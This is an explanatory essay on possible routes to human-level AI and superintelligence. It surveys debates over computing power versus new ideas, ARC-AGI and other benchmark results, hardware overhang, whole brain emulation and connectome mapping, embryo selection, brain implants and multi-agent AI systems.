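McCarthy's best argument uses Moravec's own arithmetic. Moravec had estimated that the visual system performs a thousand operations on each image, and a PDP-10 needed 160 seconds to perform one of them on a million pixels. One picture would take 160,000 seconds, a little under two days. McCarthy pointed out that Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. On the newer KL-10, a picture would take 32,000 seconds, or about nine hours. If anyone knew a brute-force method for vision, Moravec could demonstrate it on a single photograph by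 running the computer overnight.

A slow computer can run the same program as a fast one, given enough memory, so slow hardware doesn't explain why nobody produced this demonstration. Slow hardware does limit the trial and error that Moravec was relying on, because at nine hours per picture, a researcher gets fewer than a thousand tries a year. Moravec also recalled needing "enormously more memory".

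According to Moravec, McCarthy used to joke that AI was waiting for 2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins. Scientific breakthroughs of that kind can't be bought on a schedule the way computing power can. In 1974 Moravec thought that an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could connect a million microprocessors within about ten years, for a few billion dollars.

McCarthy's doubt about the ideas of his time has held up well. A billion times the power of a PDP-10 is about 10^15 operations per second, roughly the peak speed of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. Nobody has got human-level intelligence by running the AI programs of 1976 on such a chip, and the best systems today depend on methods invented later. His claim about the computers of 1976 is much harder to test, because every failure might only mean that nobody has found the right program yet.

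### Brooks on where the ingenuity went

Sutton concluded from the history of AI that general methods with plenty of computing power work best. A week after he published *The Bitter Lesson*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* that AI still relied on human ingenuity, which researchers had moved to other parts of the work and stopped counting. People still design the network, choose how to train it, and collect and label the examples. They had also built into photo-labelling networks the assumption that an object can appear anywhere in the picture. Brooks thought that making a network learn this would multiply the cost of training many times over.

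He also gave an example of what can go wrong when people leave knowledge out. A network for self-driving cars mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. People don't make this mistake, because they know stop signs are red and speed limit signs are white. But a camera records different colours from the same sign at noon and at dusk. Human vision corrects for this, but the network had not learned to do so after training on tens of millions of images.

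Brooks also thought the economics counted against Sutton's argument. Some computer architects were reporting that the time it took for computing power on a single chip to double was growing from one year to twenty. A self-driving car's computers needed about 2,500 watts, compared with about 20 for a brain.

Brooks's predictions about cost have done badly so far. Vision transformers, a kind of network that Google researchers introduced in 2020, have much less built-in knowledge about images than older networks, yet they matched or beat those networks when they had enough images to learn from. Computing for AI also kept getting cheaper, and companies spent far more on it. Brooks was right that university departments would not be able to afford the largest training runs. His main point about ingenuity also still holds, since people designed vision transformers too. But it doesn't contradict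 Sutton as much as Brooks suggests, because Sutton wants people to put their ingenuity into learning methods.

### Yudkowsky: nobody knows how much is enough

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, made a more fundamental objection to Moravec's forecasts. He wrote the essay as a dialogue between himself, an imaginary Moravec and several later forecasters. He argues that the arrival of AGI depends on three things:

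1. how much computing power is available;
2. how much people know about building minds;
3. how much computing a mind requires, given what people know.

The computing power needed for AGI falls as knowledge of how to build it grows. AGI becomes possible when the available computing power, which is rising, reaches that requirement. Forecasters can graph the available power, but they have no good way to measure the knowledge, and they know almost nothing about how it changes the amount of power required.

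Suppose that available computing doubles every two years and that better methods halve the amount needed over the same period. The gap between the two then shrinks by a factor of four every two years. If today's methods need a thousand times the computing available, the gap closes in about ten years. A millionfold gap takes about twenty years, and a billionfold gap about thirty. If the methods never improve, a millionfold gap takes about forty years. We can't determine which of these cases we are in by measuring the brain.

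Yudkowsky compares computing with electricity to make the same point. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. Machines and brains use energy in completely different ways, and he expects the same to be true of computing. The comparison is slightly unfair to Moravec, who had at least one case in which a machine and a piece of the brain did similar work. He estimated how much computing an efficient program would need to do the retina's job.

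Yudkowsky is also confident that a good enough designer could build a human-level mind with less computing than a brain uses. Neurons are so slow that the brain has to do nearly everything in parallel. A fast processor can imitate a thousand slow parts running in parallel by doing their steps one after another, but the slow parts can't always match the processor, because some steps need the result of the step before. He adds that the brain's computation uses about half a million times more energy than the physical minimum. That is weaker support, since the brain could waste energy on every signal and still need all of the signals. To gauge how far methods could improve, he imagines a textbook from the future that explains how to build AI on a home computer from 1995, which goes nearly as far as McCarthy did.

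History supports his warning about dates. In 1988 Moravec estimated the brain's computing power at 10 trillion operations per second. By his own account, several supercomputers had passed that speed by the early 2000s, and in 2004 Virginia Tech reached it with 1,100 Macintoshes for about six million dollars. No human-level AI followed. Moravec noted that these machines weren't available for robotics, but it is hard to believe that access to one would have enabled a robotics laboratory to build human-level AI. Researchers at the time had no standard way to turn much more computing into much better results. Yudkowsky's example is the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict how people would rate films. The winning entry in 2007 averaged 107 models, because making one neural network much bigger didn't help.

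The main target of his essay was a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, who estimated how much computing it would take to train a model comparable to a brain. The report put the chance of "transformative AI" at 10% by 2031 and 50% by 2052, according to *Biological Anchors*, a blog post on the dispute. Cotra allowed for better methods by assuming that the computing needed for a given result halves every two to three years. Yudkowsky replied that, on this assumption, someone with the methods of 2006 and about fifty times the computing should be able to match any AI of 2021, which he found absurd.

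In the dialogue, the character who speaks for Open Philanthropy reasonably answers that if new knowledge can only reduce the computing required, an estimate based on the brain is at least a useful upper limit. Yudkowsky grants that there is "some justice" in this, but he doubts that the method the estimate assumes would work at all. He guessed that a GPT model scaled up to the size of a brain would stop improving not far beyond the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020.

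That guess looks wrong. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review of the forecast, larger models have mostly kept improving as predicted, and no new paradigm of the kind Yudkowsky expected has appeared. He can reply that he meant the exact GPT design and the training methods of 2021, and that later models also learn by trial and error and do more computing before they answer.

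He did better on Cotra's date, which was about twenty years too late according to the same review, mainly because methods improved much faster than the report assumed. But when another forecaster put the measured rates of growth into a later version of Cotra's model, it gave 2030. So estimates based on the brain may be more useful than he claimed, if forecasters get the rate of improvement right. Nobody can judge that properly until AGI arrives.

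### LeCun's four-year-old

In a lecture in Paris on 16 September 2026, LeCun said that large language models are not a viable path to systems with intelligence like ours, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine*. His reason, quoted in Xataka's *El gran baño de realidad de Yann LeCun*, is that such a model has a gigantic memory and can retrieve from it but does not invent new solutions.

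He often compares the models with small children. Kiến Thức's *bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh ngang con người* gives his figures:

- A model trains on about 20 trillion tokens, or pieces of words, at 3 bytes each. That makes 60 trillion bytes.
- A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and about 2 million bytes a second reach the brain from the eyes. That makes 115 trillion bytes, which he rounds to 100 trillion.

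A small child has taken in at least as many bytes of data as a language model, nearly all of it about the physical world. That is a good reason to doubt that the internet contains everything a mind could need. But counting bytes gives an hour of looking at the same wall as much weight as a shelf of books. Children born blind also learn to reason well, so visual data can't be essential, although they still learn from touching things and moving around.

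*A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that LeCun left Meta to build "world models" at his own company, AMI. A world model predicts what will happen next in a system's surroundings, including the effects of the system's own actions. LeCun's design is the Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA). One network turns camera images into a short numerical summary, and another predicts the summary of what comes next. Because the system doesn't have to predict every pixel, it can ignore details such as the exact movement of leaves in the wind. Its designers do have to prevent the first network from giving every scene the same summary, because the predictions would then be perfect without the system learning anything.

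Recent evidence counts against the claim that language models only retrieve. ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える* reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of problems that experts wrote to test AI. A model wouldn't solve many of those by looking up published answers. The score is weaker evidence against LeCun's claim about the physical world, because a mathematics test can't show whether a system could clear a dinner table. His own design also needs testing. If he is right, a system with a world model should learn practical skills from far less data than its rivals.

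### Chollet's puzzles

François Chollet thinks the missing ability is learning something new from very little. He said in 2024 that language models were a dead end for AGI, and that OpenAI had set the field back five to ten years by drawing money away from everything else (Afifi-Sabet, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*). He favours program synthesis, in which a system searches for a short program that reproduces the examples it has seen, while a neural network suggests where to look first.

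His test, ARC-AGI, is meant to measure this ability. Each puzzle in the early versions usually shows two to six pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rule might be to complete a pattern, or to let the shapes fall as if under gravity. A grid can have 900 squares in ten colours, so there are 10^900 possible grids of that size, and nobody can prepare by memorising them.

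Language models failed the test for years, but by July 2026 ARC Prize, the foundation that runs it, had verified a score of 97.5% for Claude Opus 5 on the original version. Models that could only recall what they had seen should have kept failing. ARC Prize had already released a new version, ARC-AGI-3, in March 2026. According to ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*, the first two versions measured "passive fluid intelligence", while ARC-AGI-3 requires a system to adapt to new interactive environments. These resemble small video games without instructions, and the player has to discover the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's paper on the new version reports that the best model at the time of its release scored 0.50%.

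Six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% at a cost of $26,000, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. That run used the standard harness (the software that connects a model to the test), which lets the model carry forward notes it selects. With a harness adapted to OpenAI's models, which also preserves the model's internal state, Astra scored 99.9%. Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels it completed with the adapted harness.

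These results count against the claim that language models are a dead end, at least as a prediction about this kind of test. Chollet's side can answer that the successful systems are more than scaled-up language models. The two harnesses give this some support, since a better design for managing memory added 37 points with the same model. But Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that Astra was trained on more than 100,000 units of his company's hardware, so it is not an example of good ideas succeeding with modest computing power.

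ARC Prize does not regard a perfect score as proof of AGI, because the test environments are small and closed, their goals are fixed, and the same action always has the same result. None of this is true of ordinary life. The objection is fair, but it also means success on the test can no longer help decide between Chollet's view and its rivals. Anyone who still thinks an ability is missing needs to name it and design a test for it, preferably before the models pass.

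### Finding the principles on a small machine

If the missing thing is an idea, the way to human-level AI is to work out what thinking requires and then build it. McCarthy mostly tried to do this by hand, by writing common-sense knowledge in formal logic. Alan Turing had already explained in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) why that might take too long. He guessed that a machine would need about a billion binary digits of storage to pass for a person in conversation, and he wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. Sixty people who worked at his speed every day for fifty years would produce:

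60 × 1,000 × 365 × 50 ≈ 1.1 billion digits

Turing wanted a quicker method than programming knowledge by hand, so he suggested building a "child machine", a much simpler program that could learn, and then educating it. Nearly everyone in AI, including Sutton, LeCun and the companies that train language models, now prefers programs that learn to programs with handwritten knowledge. People who put ideas first differ in expecting the right learner to need far less computing power and data than present models.

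Small systems provide some evidence for this. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a 75-million-parameter model designed around the puzzles. For example, it preserves the two-dimensional layout of the grids. The model solved about 76% of the public puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, and training and answering together took a little over four hours on one H100. At the chip's peak speed, that is about 1.5 × 10^19 operations, roughly 20,000 times fewer than GPT-3's training took. This is much what Brooks would have predicted. However, the same approach scored only about 17% on ARC-AGI-2.

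*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes AlexNot, a program by Case and Danger that uses no neural network. AlexNot proposes short programs, keeps the ones that best explain the examples, alters them and tries again. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using 30 seconds of processor time on each. If the processor carried out ten billion instructions a second, that is 300 billion instructions per puzzle. A PDP-10 would have needed about three and a half days to do the same work, if the program fitted in its memory. So McCarthy may have been right that the computers of his day could do much more than anyone had got them to do, but AlexNot's score is a long way from human-level intelligence. Neither system has to hold a conversation or learn a trade, and nobody knows how much computing their methods would need for that.

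### Hardware overhang

If AI lacks the right ideas, computers will keep improving while people look for them. The longer the search takes, the more computing power will be available when it succeeds. Writers on AI call this surplus a hardware overhang.

*Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) starts from an argument it attributes to Moravec, Vinge and others that cheap computing beyond the level of the brain would arrive within decades, and that the software would probably follow within another two decades. The paper examines what would happen if the software took longer to develop than the hardware. Sandberg's summary of their talk, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), concludes that an early singularity would probably be slower and more predictable than a late one.

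Suppose a human-level program needs 10^14 operations per second, Moravec's last figure for the brain. If someone discovers it when the largest computer runs at that speed, the result is one mind that thinks about as fast as a person. Running two, or one that thinks twice as fast, requires better hardware. If the discovery comes twenty years later, and computing power has doubled every two years, the largest computer can run a thousand copies on the first day, or it might run one copy a thousand times faster if the program can use the power that way. The faster copy would be a weak superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, and it would arrive with no period of ordinary human-level AI to give warning.

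The overhang today could be much larger. A hundred thousand chips like the H100 have a combined peak speed of about 10^20 operations per second, enough for a million such minds if memory and communication weren't limiting. Companies already own clusters of this size, so they could use the discovery without building anything first.

A sudden rise requires most of the missing knowledge to arrive at once. If useful ideas come one at a time, companies will apply each of them to their largest computers as soon as they can, and ability will rise in steps. That is closer to what has happened with language models, whose developers have used new hardware almost as fast as manufacturers could supply it. But an overhang is still possible, because a method that needed a thousandth of the computing power for the same result would suddenly leave every busy cluster with far more than its work required.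 Nobody could predict this from a graph of computing power, because the timing would depend on when somebody had the idea.

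## Routes through the human brain: imitation, emulation, enhancement and networks

The human brain already uses whatever methods human-level intelligence requires. Researchers who lack the ideas McCarthy was waiting for could therefore study how the brain learns, copy a particular brain whole, improve brains with genetics or implants, or get more out of existing minds by connecting them better.

### Imitating how the brain learns

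In 1998 Bostrom argued that neuroscientists could supply the missing software. A brain-like machine would need fast hardware, which he estimated would have to perform between 10^14 and 10^17 operations per second, as well as learning rules, a suitable starting structure and plenty of sensory input. Cameras, microphones and touch sensors could already provide the input. He thought that the brain probably used very few learning rules, "maybe as few as two or three", and that scientists were not far from knowing them.

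The starting structure worried him more. If every mental ability depended on its own intricate inborn circuit, researchers would have to copy an enormous number of circuits. Bostrom thought this unlikely, because the cortex, the outer layer that does most high-level thinking, seems to start out as general-purpose tissue:

- In newborn ferrets whose hearing region received signals from the eyes instead of the ears, that region became sensitive to visual features.
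- People who have been blind from an early age can use their visual cortex to read Braille.
- After damage early in life, other parts of the cortex can often take over the work of the lost part.
- The cortex has much the same layers and circuits in different regions, and even in different species.

Seeing, hearing and touch all involve finding patterns in a stream of signals, so the ferret experiment provides less evidence about language or planning. Other parts of the brain are less flexible than the cortex. People who lose the hippocampus can't learn new facts, and no other region takes over. The cortex may be a general learner, but it learns with the help of older structures that evolved for particular jobs.

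Some whales have much bigger cortices than we do but no abstract language, which is a problem for the argument. Bostrom replied that the difference might be due to a few simple settings, such as an inborn drive to learn about abstract relationships. Human intelligence evolved quickly, so evolution can't have built much detailed content into the extra cortex. This is plausible, but nobody had found the settings, which a designer would need to know.

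Bostrom's "wild guess" was that neuroscientists would understand enough to make the approach work by about 2012, but they didn't. That year Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton won a major image-recognition contest with a network of about 60 million parameters. They trained it with backpropagation, a method Bostrom had more or less dismissed.

Backpropagation works backwards from the error in a network's output to find how much each connection contributed to it. Bostrom wrote that it worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but "doesn't scale well", because training time rose sharply as networks grew. He also doubted that anyone could supply the right answer for every output in realistic situations. He had more hope for Hebbian learning, which strengthens the connections between neurons that fire together and is closer to what brains do.

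He was right about how much computation was needed. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 operations, which would have taken the fastest supercomputer of December 1997 more than 6,000 years. But computers became fast enough. The other problem largely went away when developers trained networks to predict the next word of a text, because the text contains the answer. This is one of the best examples on Moravec's side. The method already existed but looked like a dead end for years, mainly because nobody could run it at the size where it worked well. Developers also needed new network designs, so computing power alone was not enough.

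Bostrom's plasticity argument has held up better than his plan to use neuroscience. A single general learning method now handles images, sound and text, much as one kind of tissue does in the cortex. But engineers developed it without discovering the brain's learning rules, and *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) describes modern AI architectures as "fundamentally different from brains". By 2026, ordinary AI research was doing most of the work that Bostrom had hoped neuroscience would do.

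### Copying a whole brain

Whole brain emulation needs less insight. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) proposed scanning a particular brain in detail and building a software model faithful enough to behave in essentially the same way. By their definition, an emulation has to produce the right outward results through the same internal causes, whereas a simulation only has to produce the results.

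*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues) gives the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style very well, but a diary contains far too little information to reconstruct the writer's brain. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary doesn't mention, the model would probably invent one, while an emulation would either find the memory or report that there was none.

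The 2008 roadmap has three steps:

1. **Scanning.** Technicians preserve a dead brain chemically, cut it into extremely thin slices and photograph every slice through a microscope. The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres across, so experts at a 2007 workshop wanted images that resolve details of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres.
2. **Translation.** Software lines up the images, traces each neuron from slice to slice, finds the synapses and identifies the types of cell. It then estimates how each part behaves and puts everything in a database.
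3. **Simulation.** A computer uses the database to update the state of every simulated neuron from moment to moment, while a simulated body and environment supply sensations and respond to the brain's commands.

To model a piece of cortex, programmers need to know what its parts are, how they connect and how each one responds to its neighbours, but not why it is organised that way. If this knowledge is enough, intelligence should appear in the model whether or not anyone understands it.

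Brain emulation assumes that a simulation can leave out everything below some level of detail and still reproduce how the brain works. Someone emulating an old computer can reproduce its logic and ignore the electric currents in its chips, because small differences in the currents don't change the logic. Sandberg and Bostrom call this scale separation. Turbulent fluids don't have it, since tiny movements affect large ones, and if brains also lacked it, emulation would be infeasible.

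In an informal poll, most workshop participants guessed that an emulation would have to include at least the timing of each neuron's signals, and perhaps its electrical and chemical state. Two were more optimistic about coarser models, and two thought early emulations might have to include the states and positions of groups of proteins. No experiment has since settled how much detail is needed, and each extra level requires much more computing power.

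### The maps that exist

Scanning and tracing have improved greatly. A connectome is a map of every neuron and connection in all or part of a nervous system.

| Year | Animal and region | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | roundworm, whole nervous system | 302 |
| 2023 | fruit fly larva, brain | about 3,000 |
| 2024 | adult female fruit fly, brain | almost 140,000 |
| 2025 | mouse, one cubic millimetre of visual cortex | about 120,000 |
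| 2026 | adult male fruit fly, brain and nerve cord | 166,700 |

The 2024 map contains roughly 50 million synapses, according to Neuroscience News' *First Full Brain Map of Adult Fruit Fly Created*. Two maps from 2026 add the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. A team led from Harvard and Princeton published one in June (AZoLifeSciences, *New Open Access Connectome Unveils Intricate Fruit Fly Neural Connections*, 2026), and a consortium that included the Janelia Research Campus and Google published a map of the male fly in September. With the nerve cord included, a model brain can in principle send realistic commands to a model body.

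Mapping the male fly's central nervous system took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*. At 1,800 working hours a year, that is about half an hour per neuron. The 86 billion neurons of a human brain would take about 23 million years of work at the same rate, and many of them are far larger and more tangled than a fly's. Emulating a human brain therefore depends on software taking over nearly all the checking.

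Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of mapping one neuron has fallen from about $16,500 in the original worm project to roughly $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, mapping a mouse brain's 70 million neurons would still cost $7 billion, and mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion.

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that a mouse connectome could take up to 17 years and that human proofreading alone could cost $7 billion to $21 billion. In January 2026 Schons argued in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* that five years and $100 million, about $1.40 per neuron, might be enough. He cited a gel that swells brain tissue to twenty times its size so that light microscopes can image it, protein labels that give each neuron its own colour, and a Google program that traces neurons automatically. Each works on small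 samples, but nobody has yet combined them on a whole mouse brain, so his estimate could easily be too low.

The largest human sample mapped in this detail is also about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of a brain, and people had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. Storing images of a whole human brain would take at least 2 zettabytes, enough to fill two billion one-terabyte drives, though new compression methods can shrink such data up to 128-fold.

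### Why a wiring diagram is not a working model

Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that a connectome gives the number of synapses between each pair of neurons, but not the exact strength of each synapse, how long a signal takes to cross it, or how readily each neuron fires.

The best-known model of the fly brain, which Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024, deals with this by guessing. Each simulated neuron adds up its incoming signals, loses some of the total over time, and fires if the total reaches a threshold. All of the neurons have the same threshold and the same delays. When neuron j fires, the effect on neuron i is:

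g × s × A

Here A is the number of synapses from neuron j to neuron i, s is +1 if j excites other neurons and −1 if it inhibits them, and g is one constant for the whole brain, which the researchers found by trial and error.

Suppose a neuron receives 40 synapses from one cell and 10 from another. The model makes the first cell four times as influential as the second. But if each of the second cell's synapses is eight times as strong as each of the first's, the second cell actually has twice the influence.

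Even so, when the researchers switched on the simulated fly's sugar-sensing neurons, the model correctly predicted which neurons respond to taste and which ones flies need in order to start feeding. The wiring evidently contains a lot of information about what a fly's brain does.

A wiring diagram may tell us less about a mammal's brain than about a fly's. Mineault points out that fly brains are very similar to one another and that wiring determines much of what they do, whereas much of what the mammalian cortex does is learned. The cortex's flexibility, which encouraged Bostrom in 1998, therefore makes emulation harder. The more a brain learns, the more its behavior depends on the strengths of its synapses, which we can't find by counting synapses.

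Recordings of living brains could fill in the missing values, but recording is harder than mapping because a living brain has to be measured as it works, while a dead one can be studied under a microscope for years. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no one has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. The best results are about 80% of the brain in larval zebrafish, about half of the neurons in the worm, and a million neurons in the mouse, or around 1%. Most of these methods are too slow to detect individual nerve signals.

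Recording neurons' activity is often not enough to show how they affect each other. If two neurons always fire together, one may be driving the other, or a third may be driving both. Researchers can find out by switching one of them on with light, but they would have to do this for a huge number of neurons. They also need the wiring and the recordings to come from the same animal, which is very rare. Most models also leave out hormones, other chemical signals and the lasting changes in synapses that make up learning. Without those changes, even an otherwise perfect copy of a brain couldn't form new memories, which would make it a poor researcher.

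### Flies, worms and a warning about demonstrations

In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems claimed the first whole-brain emulation to produce several behaviours in a simulated body. Its virtual fly walked, rubbed its front feet together and drank from a bowl. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the brain was based on Shiu's 2024 model, and Eon had not released the new part, the connection between brain and body.

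The connection between a simulated brain and its body matters a great deal. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) attached the connectome of a worm to the simulated body of a fly and trained an artificial network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The simulated fly walked like a real one. A worm has no legs, so its wiring can't have contained instructions for using six of them. The ability to walk came from the trained network rather than the worm's brain.

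The experiment shows that lifelike behaviour can't establish that a brain model is accurate, because a flexible enough connection can make up for almost any brain. It doesn't show that Eon's fly works this way. A better test would be to scramble the connectome and see whether the behaviour gets worse. Mineault looked into the many virtual flies that people posted after the male connectome appeared, including one that played the video game Beat Saber. Its creator said it had learned one track and couldn't play others. In most of the demonstrations whose code Mineault could find, the connectome wasn't controlling the behaviour from sensation to movement.

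### When emulation might arrive

Hardware is not the main obstacle for small brains. One modern chip can run a simplified model of an insect's entire nervous system. For a mouse, Zanichelli and colleagues estimate about 10^14 FLOP/s and one to two terabytes of memory. A single top AI chip is fast enough but has only 288 gigabytes of memory, so the model would need four to seven chips with fast links between them. Groups with large clusters have run models approaching the size of a human brain, with simplified neurons and without a human connectome. Researchers can use such runs to test the computers but learn almost nothing about the brain from them.

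*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* says that emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons, such as flies and bees, could arrive within a decade and cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. It estimates that a human project would cost more than $10 billion and is at least about a decade away from starting. Schons expects a human emulation "in the next few decades", and the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* gives a similar estimate. One of the institute's scientists worked on the 2025 report, so these forecasts are not independent.

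Eon plans to emulate a mouse within two years, by about March 2028. That is three years sooner than Schons's optimistic estimate for the map alone. The field's earlier forecasts are another reason for caution. In 2005 Bostrom reported that the Blue Brain project would build an accurate replica of a 10,000-neuron column of cortex in two to three years. The project published a reconstruction of a piece of rat cortex in 2015, and people still disagree about how accurate it is.

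If someone does emulate a human brain, speeding up the emulation is easier than creating it. An emulation that ran a thousand times faster would be a speed superintelligence, even if nobody had discovered how intelligence works. This makes emulation the best answer in principle to McCarthy's objection. But because the synapse strengths are missing, researchers still have to discover how a neuron's structure determines its behaviour, which would be a much smaller discovery than a theory of thought.

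### Selecting embryos

A slower way to get better minds is to change which children are born. In fertility treatment, doctors often create several embryos and implant one. Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, estimated how much parents could raise a child's IQ by choosing the embryo with the best genetic prediction:

| Selection | Average gain in IQ points |
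|---|---|
| best of 2 | 4.2 |
| best of 10 | 11.5 |
| best of 100 | 18.8 |
| best of 1,000 | 24.3 |
| best of 10, for 5 generations | less than 65 |
| best of 10, for 10 generations | less than 130 |
| all helpful common variants together | more than 100, less than 300 |

The first four rows follow from a simple formula. The predicted IQs of one couple's embryos form a bell curve, and Shulman and Bostrom assumed a standard deviation of 7.5 points. The gain is that spread multiplied by how many standard deviations above average the best of n embryos is likely to be:

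- best of 2: 0.56 × 7.5 = 4.2
- best of 10: 1.54 × 7.5 = 11.5
- best of 100: 2.51 × 7.5 = 18.8
- best of 1,000: 3.24 × 7.5 = 24.3

The gain from selecting among embryos grows more slowly as the number of embryos increases. Most embryos are near the average, but among ten there is a good chance that one is well above it. Embryos further above the average are much rarer, so finding one requires many more to choose from. Going from one embryo to ten adds 11.5 IQ points, the next ninety add 7.3, and the next nine hundred add only 5.5.

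Selecting embryos over several generations avoids this. Five rounds of ten use only about fifty embryos, but each round starts from the embryos chosen in the last and mixes their genes again. EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* describes how to select this way in the laboratory without waiting for each generation to grow up. Technicians would select embryos, turn their stem cells into eggs and sperm, combine these into new embryos and repeat. The main obstacle is making eggs and sperm from stem cells. The IQ estimates for this method are very uncertain, because there is no known person with an IQ of 230, and the benefits of separate genes might not keep adding up.

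Real predictions are less accurate than the table assumes, so the gain is proportionally smaller. In 2013 a comment on *New article on in vitro iterated embryo selection* estimated that selecting the best of ten embryos using the genetic data of the time would gain less than 3 IQ points. A few years later, *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* put the upper limit at 9 points for predictions based on common single-letter differences in DNA.

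Parents can now buy such predictions. A reader of Aporia, an online magazine, reported in a comment that a calculator on the website of Herasight, which sells embryo screening, gives a gain of about 7 points for the best of ten embryos. A seller's calculator is weak evidence, but the figure falls between the other two. It corresponds to a spread of about 4.5 points, so a couple choosing the best of five embryos would gain about 5 points.

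A gain of seven IQ points from embryo selection would move an average child from the 50th percentile to about the 68th, which won't produce a superintelligence. The effect on a whole population could matter more, because a small shift in the average greatly changes the numbers at the extremes. If everyone gained 7 points, the share of people with an IQ above 145 would rise from about 1.3 per thousand to 5.7 per thousand. Having about four times as many exceptionally able people might speed up science, including AI research. Embryo selection requires almost no computing, but very few parents use it so far. Its main limit is the delay, since a child from an embryo selected in 2027 won't finish a doctorate until the 2050s.

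### Connecting brains to computers

Implants would work on adults, but in his 2014 book Bostrom doubted that they would lead to superintelligence. Brain surgery can cause infection and bleeding. These risks are acceptable for someone with Parkinson's disease, but much less so for a healthy person who wants to think a little better.

More importantly, he argued that most of the benefits are available without surgery. We can already search the internet with our eyes and fingers. The retina sends the brain nearly 10 million bits per second, and the visual cortex is very good at interpreting them. If each word contains about six bits of information, someone reading 250 words a minute takes in about 25 bits per second. The eye can deliver text far faster than anyone can understand it, so a faster connection to the brain would not help.

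Published speeds for getting information out of the brain are also low. In 2024 the company Neuralink said that the first person with its implant could control a cursor at 8 bits per second. *A High-Performance Speech Neuroprosthesis* (Willett and colleagues, 2023) describes an implant that turned a paralysed woman's attempts to speak into text at 62 words a minute, or about 6 bits per second on the same assumption. Both results are valuable for people who can't move or speak, but a healthy person can do as well with a mouse or a voice. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that human behaviour, from typing to playing video games, runs at about 10 bits per second. If so, the brain sets the limit, and implants are already close to it.

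Sending thoughts directly from one brain to another might get around this, since words are a slow way to express them. But brains have no common format. Computers can exchange files because engineers agreed on how to store them, whereas each brain develops its own patterns for its own concepts. Bostrom considered whether a brain could learn to use an implant, as an infant learns to use its eyes. The ferret experiment gives reason to expect that it could. But he asked why anyone would then need the implant, since the same information could go in through the eyes.

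This argument is strong for devices that provide access to information, but weaker for devices that would do part of the thinking. An artificial region of cortex that worked closely with the natural ones might add abilities that a screen could not. Nobody knows how to build one. It would need to exchange signals with a very large number of neurons, and recordings from human brains still cover only tiny areas, usually in hospital patients.

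### More minds, human or artificial

The remaining route is to improve how minds work together, until a group counts as a collective superintelligence. Bostrom expected better communication, better institutions and better ways of combining opinions to raise humanity's intelligence gradually. He thought a sudden jump was unlikely, because people have been trying to improve organisations for thousands of years.

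AI models make better subjects for experiments than companies do, because researchers can copy them exactly and measure the computing they use. Developers now often divide a task among several "agents", copies of a model that work separately and exchange messages. In *How We Built Our Multi-Agent Research System*, Anthropic (2025) found that a lead agent with several assistants beat a single agent by 90% on the company's own research test. But the group also used far more computing, which may have mattered more than the teamwork, since on a related test the amount of text agents generated explained 80% of the differences in performance.

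*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with groups, given the same tools and computing budget, across 180 combinations of models, tasks and group structures. The results depended heavily on the task. A group with a coordinator did 81% better than a single agent at financial analysis, which divides naturally into separate questions. On a planning task in which every step depended on the last, all the groups did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. Groups also stopped helping once a single agent could solve about 45% of a task.

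*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) made a similar comparison on questions that require several connected steps. With equal amounts of reasoning, single models usually matched or beat the groups. The paper uses information theory to suggest why. The summary one agent passes to another can't contain more information about the original material than the material itself does, and it usually contains less.

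Copies also tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose three agents are each right 70% of the time and vote on the answer. If their errors are independent, the majority is right 78% of the time, or 92% with eleven agents. If they all make the same errors, the majority is right 70% of the time no matter how many agents vote. Groups of people have an advantage here because their members have had different experiences.

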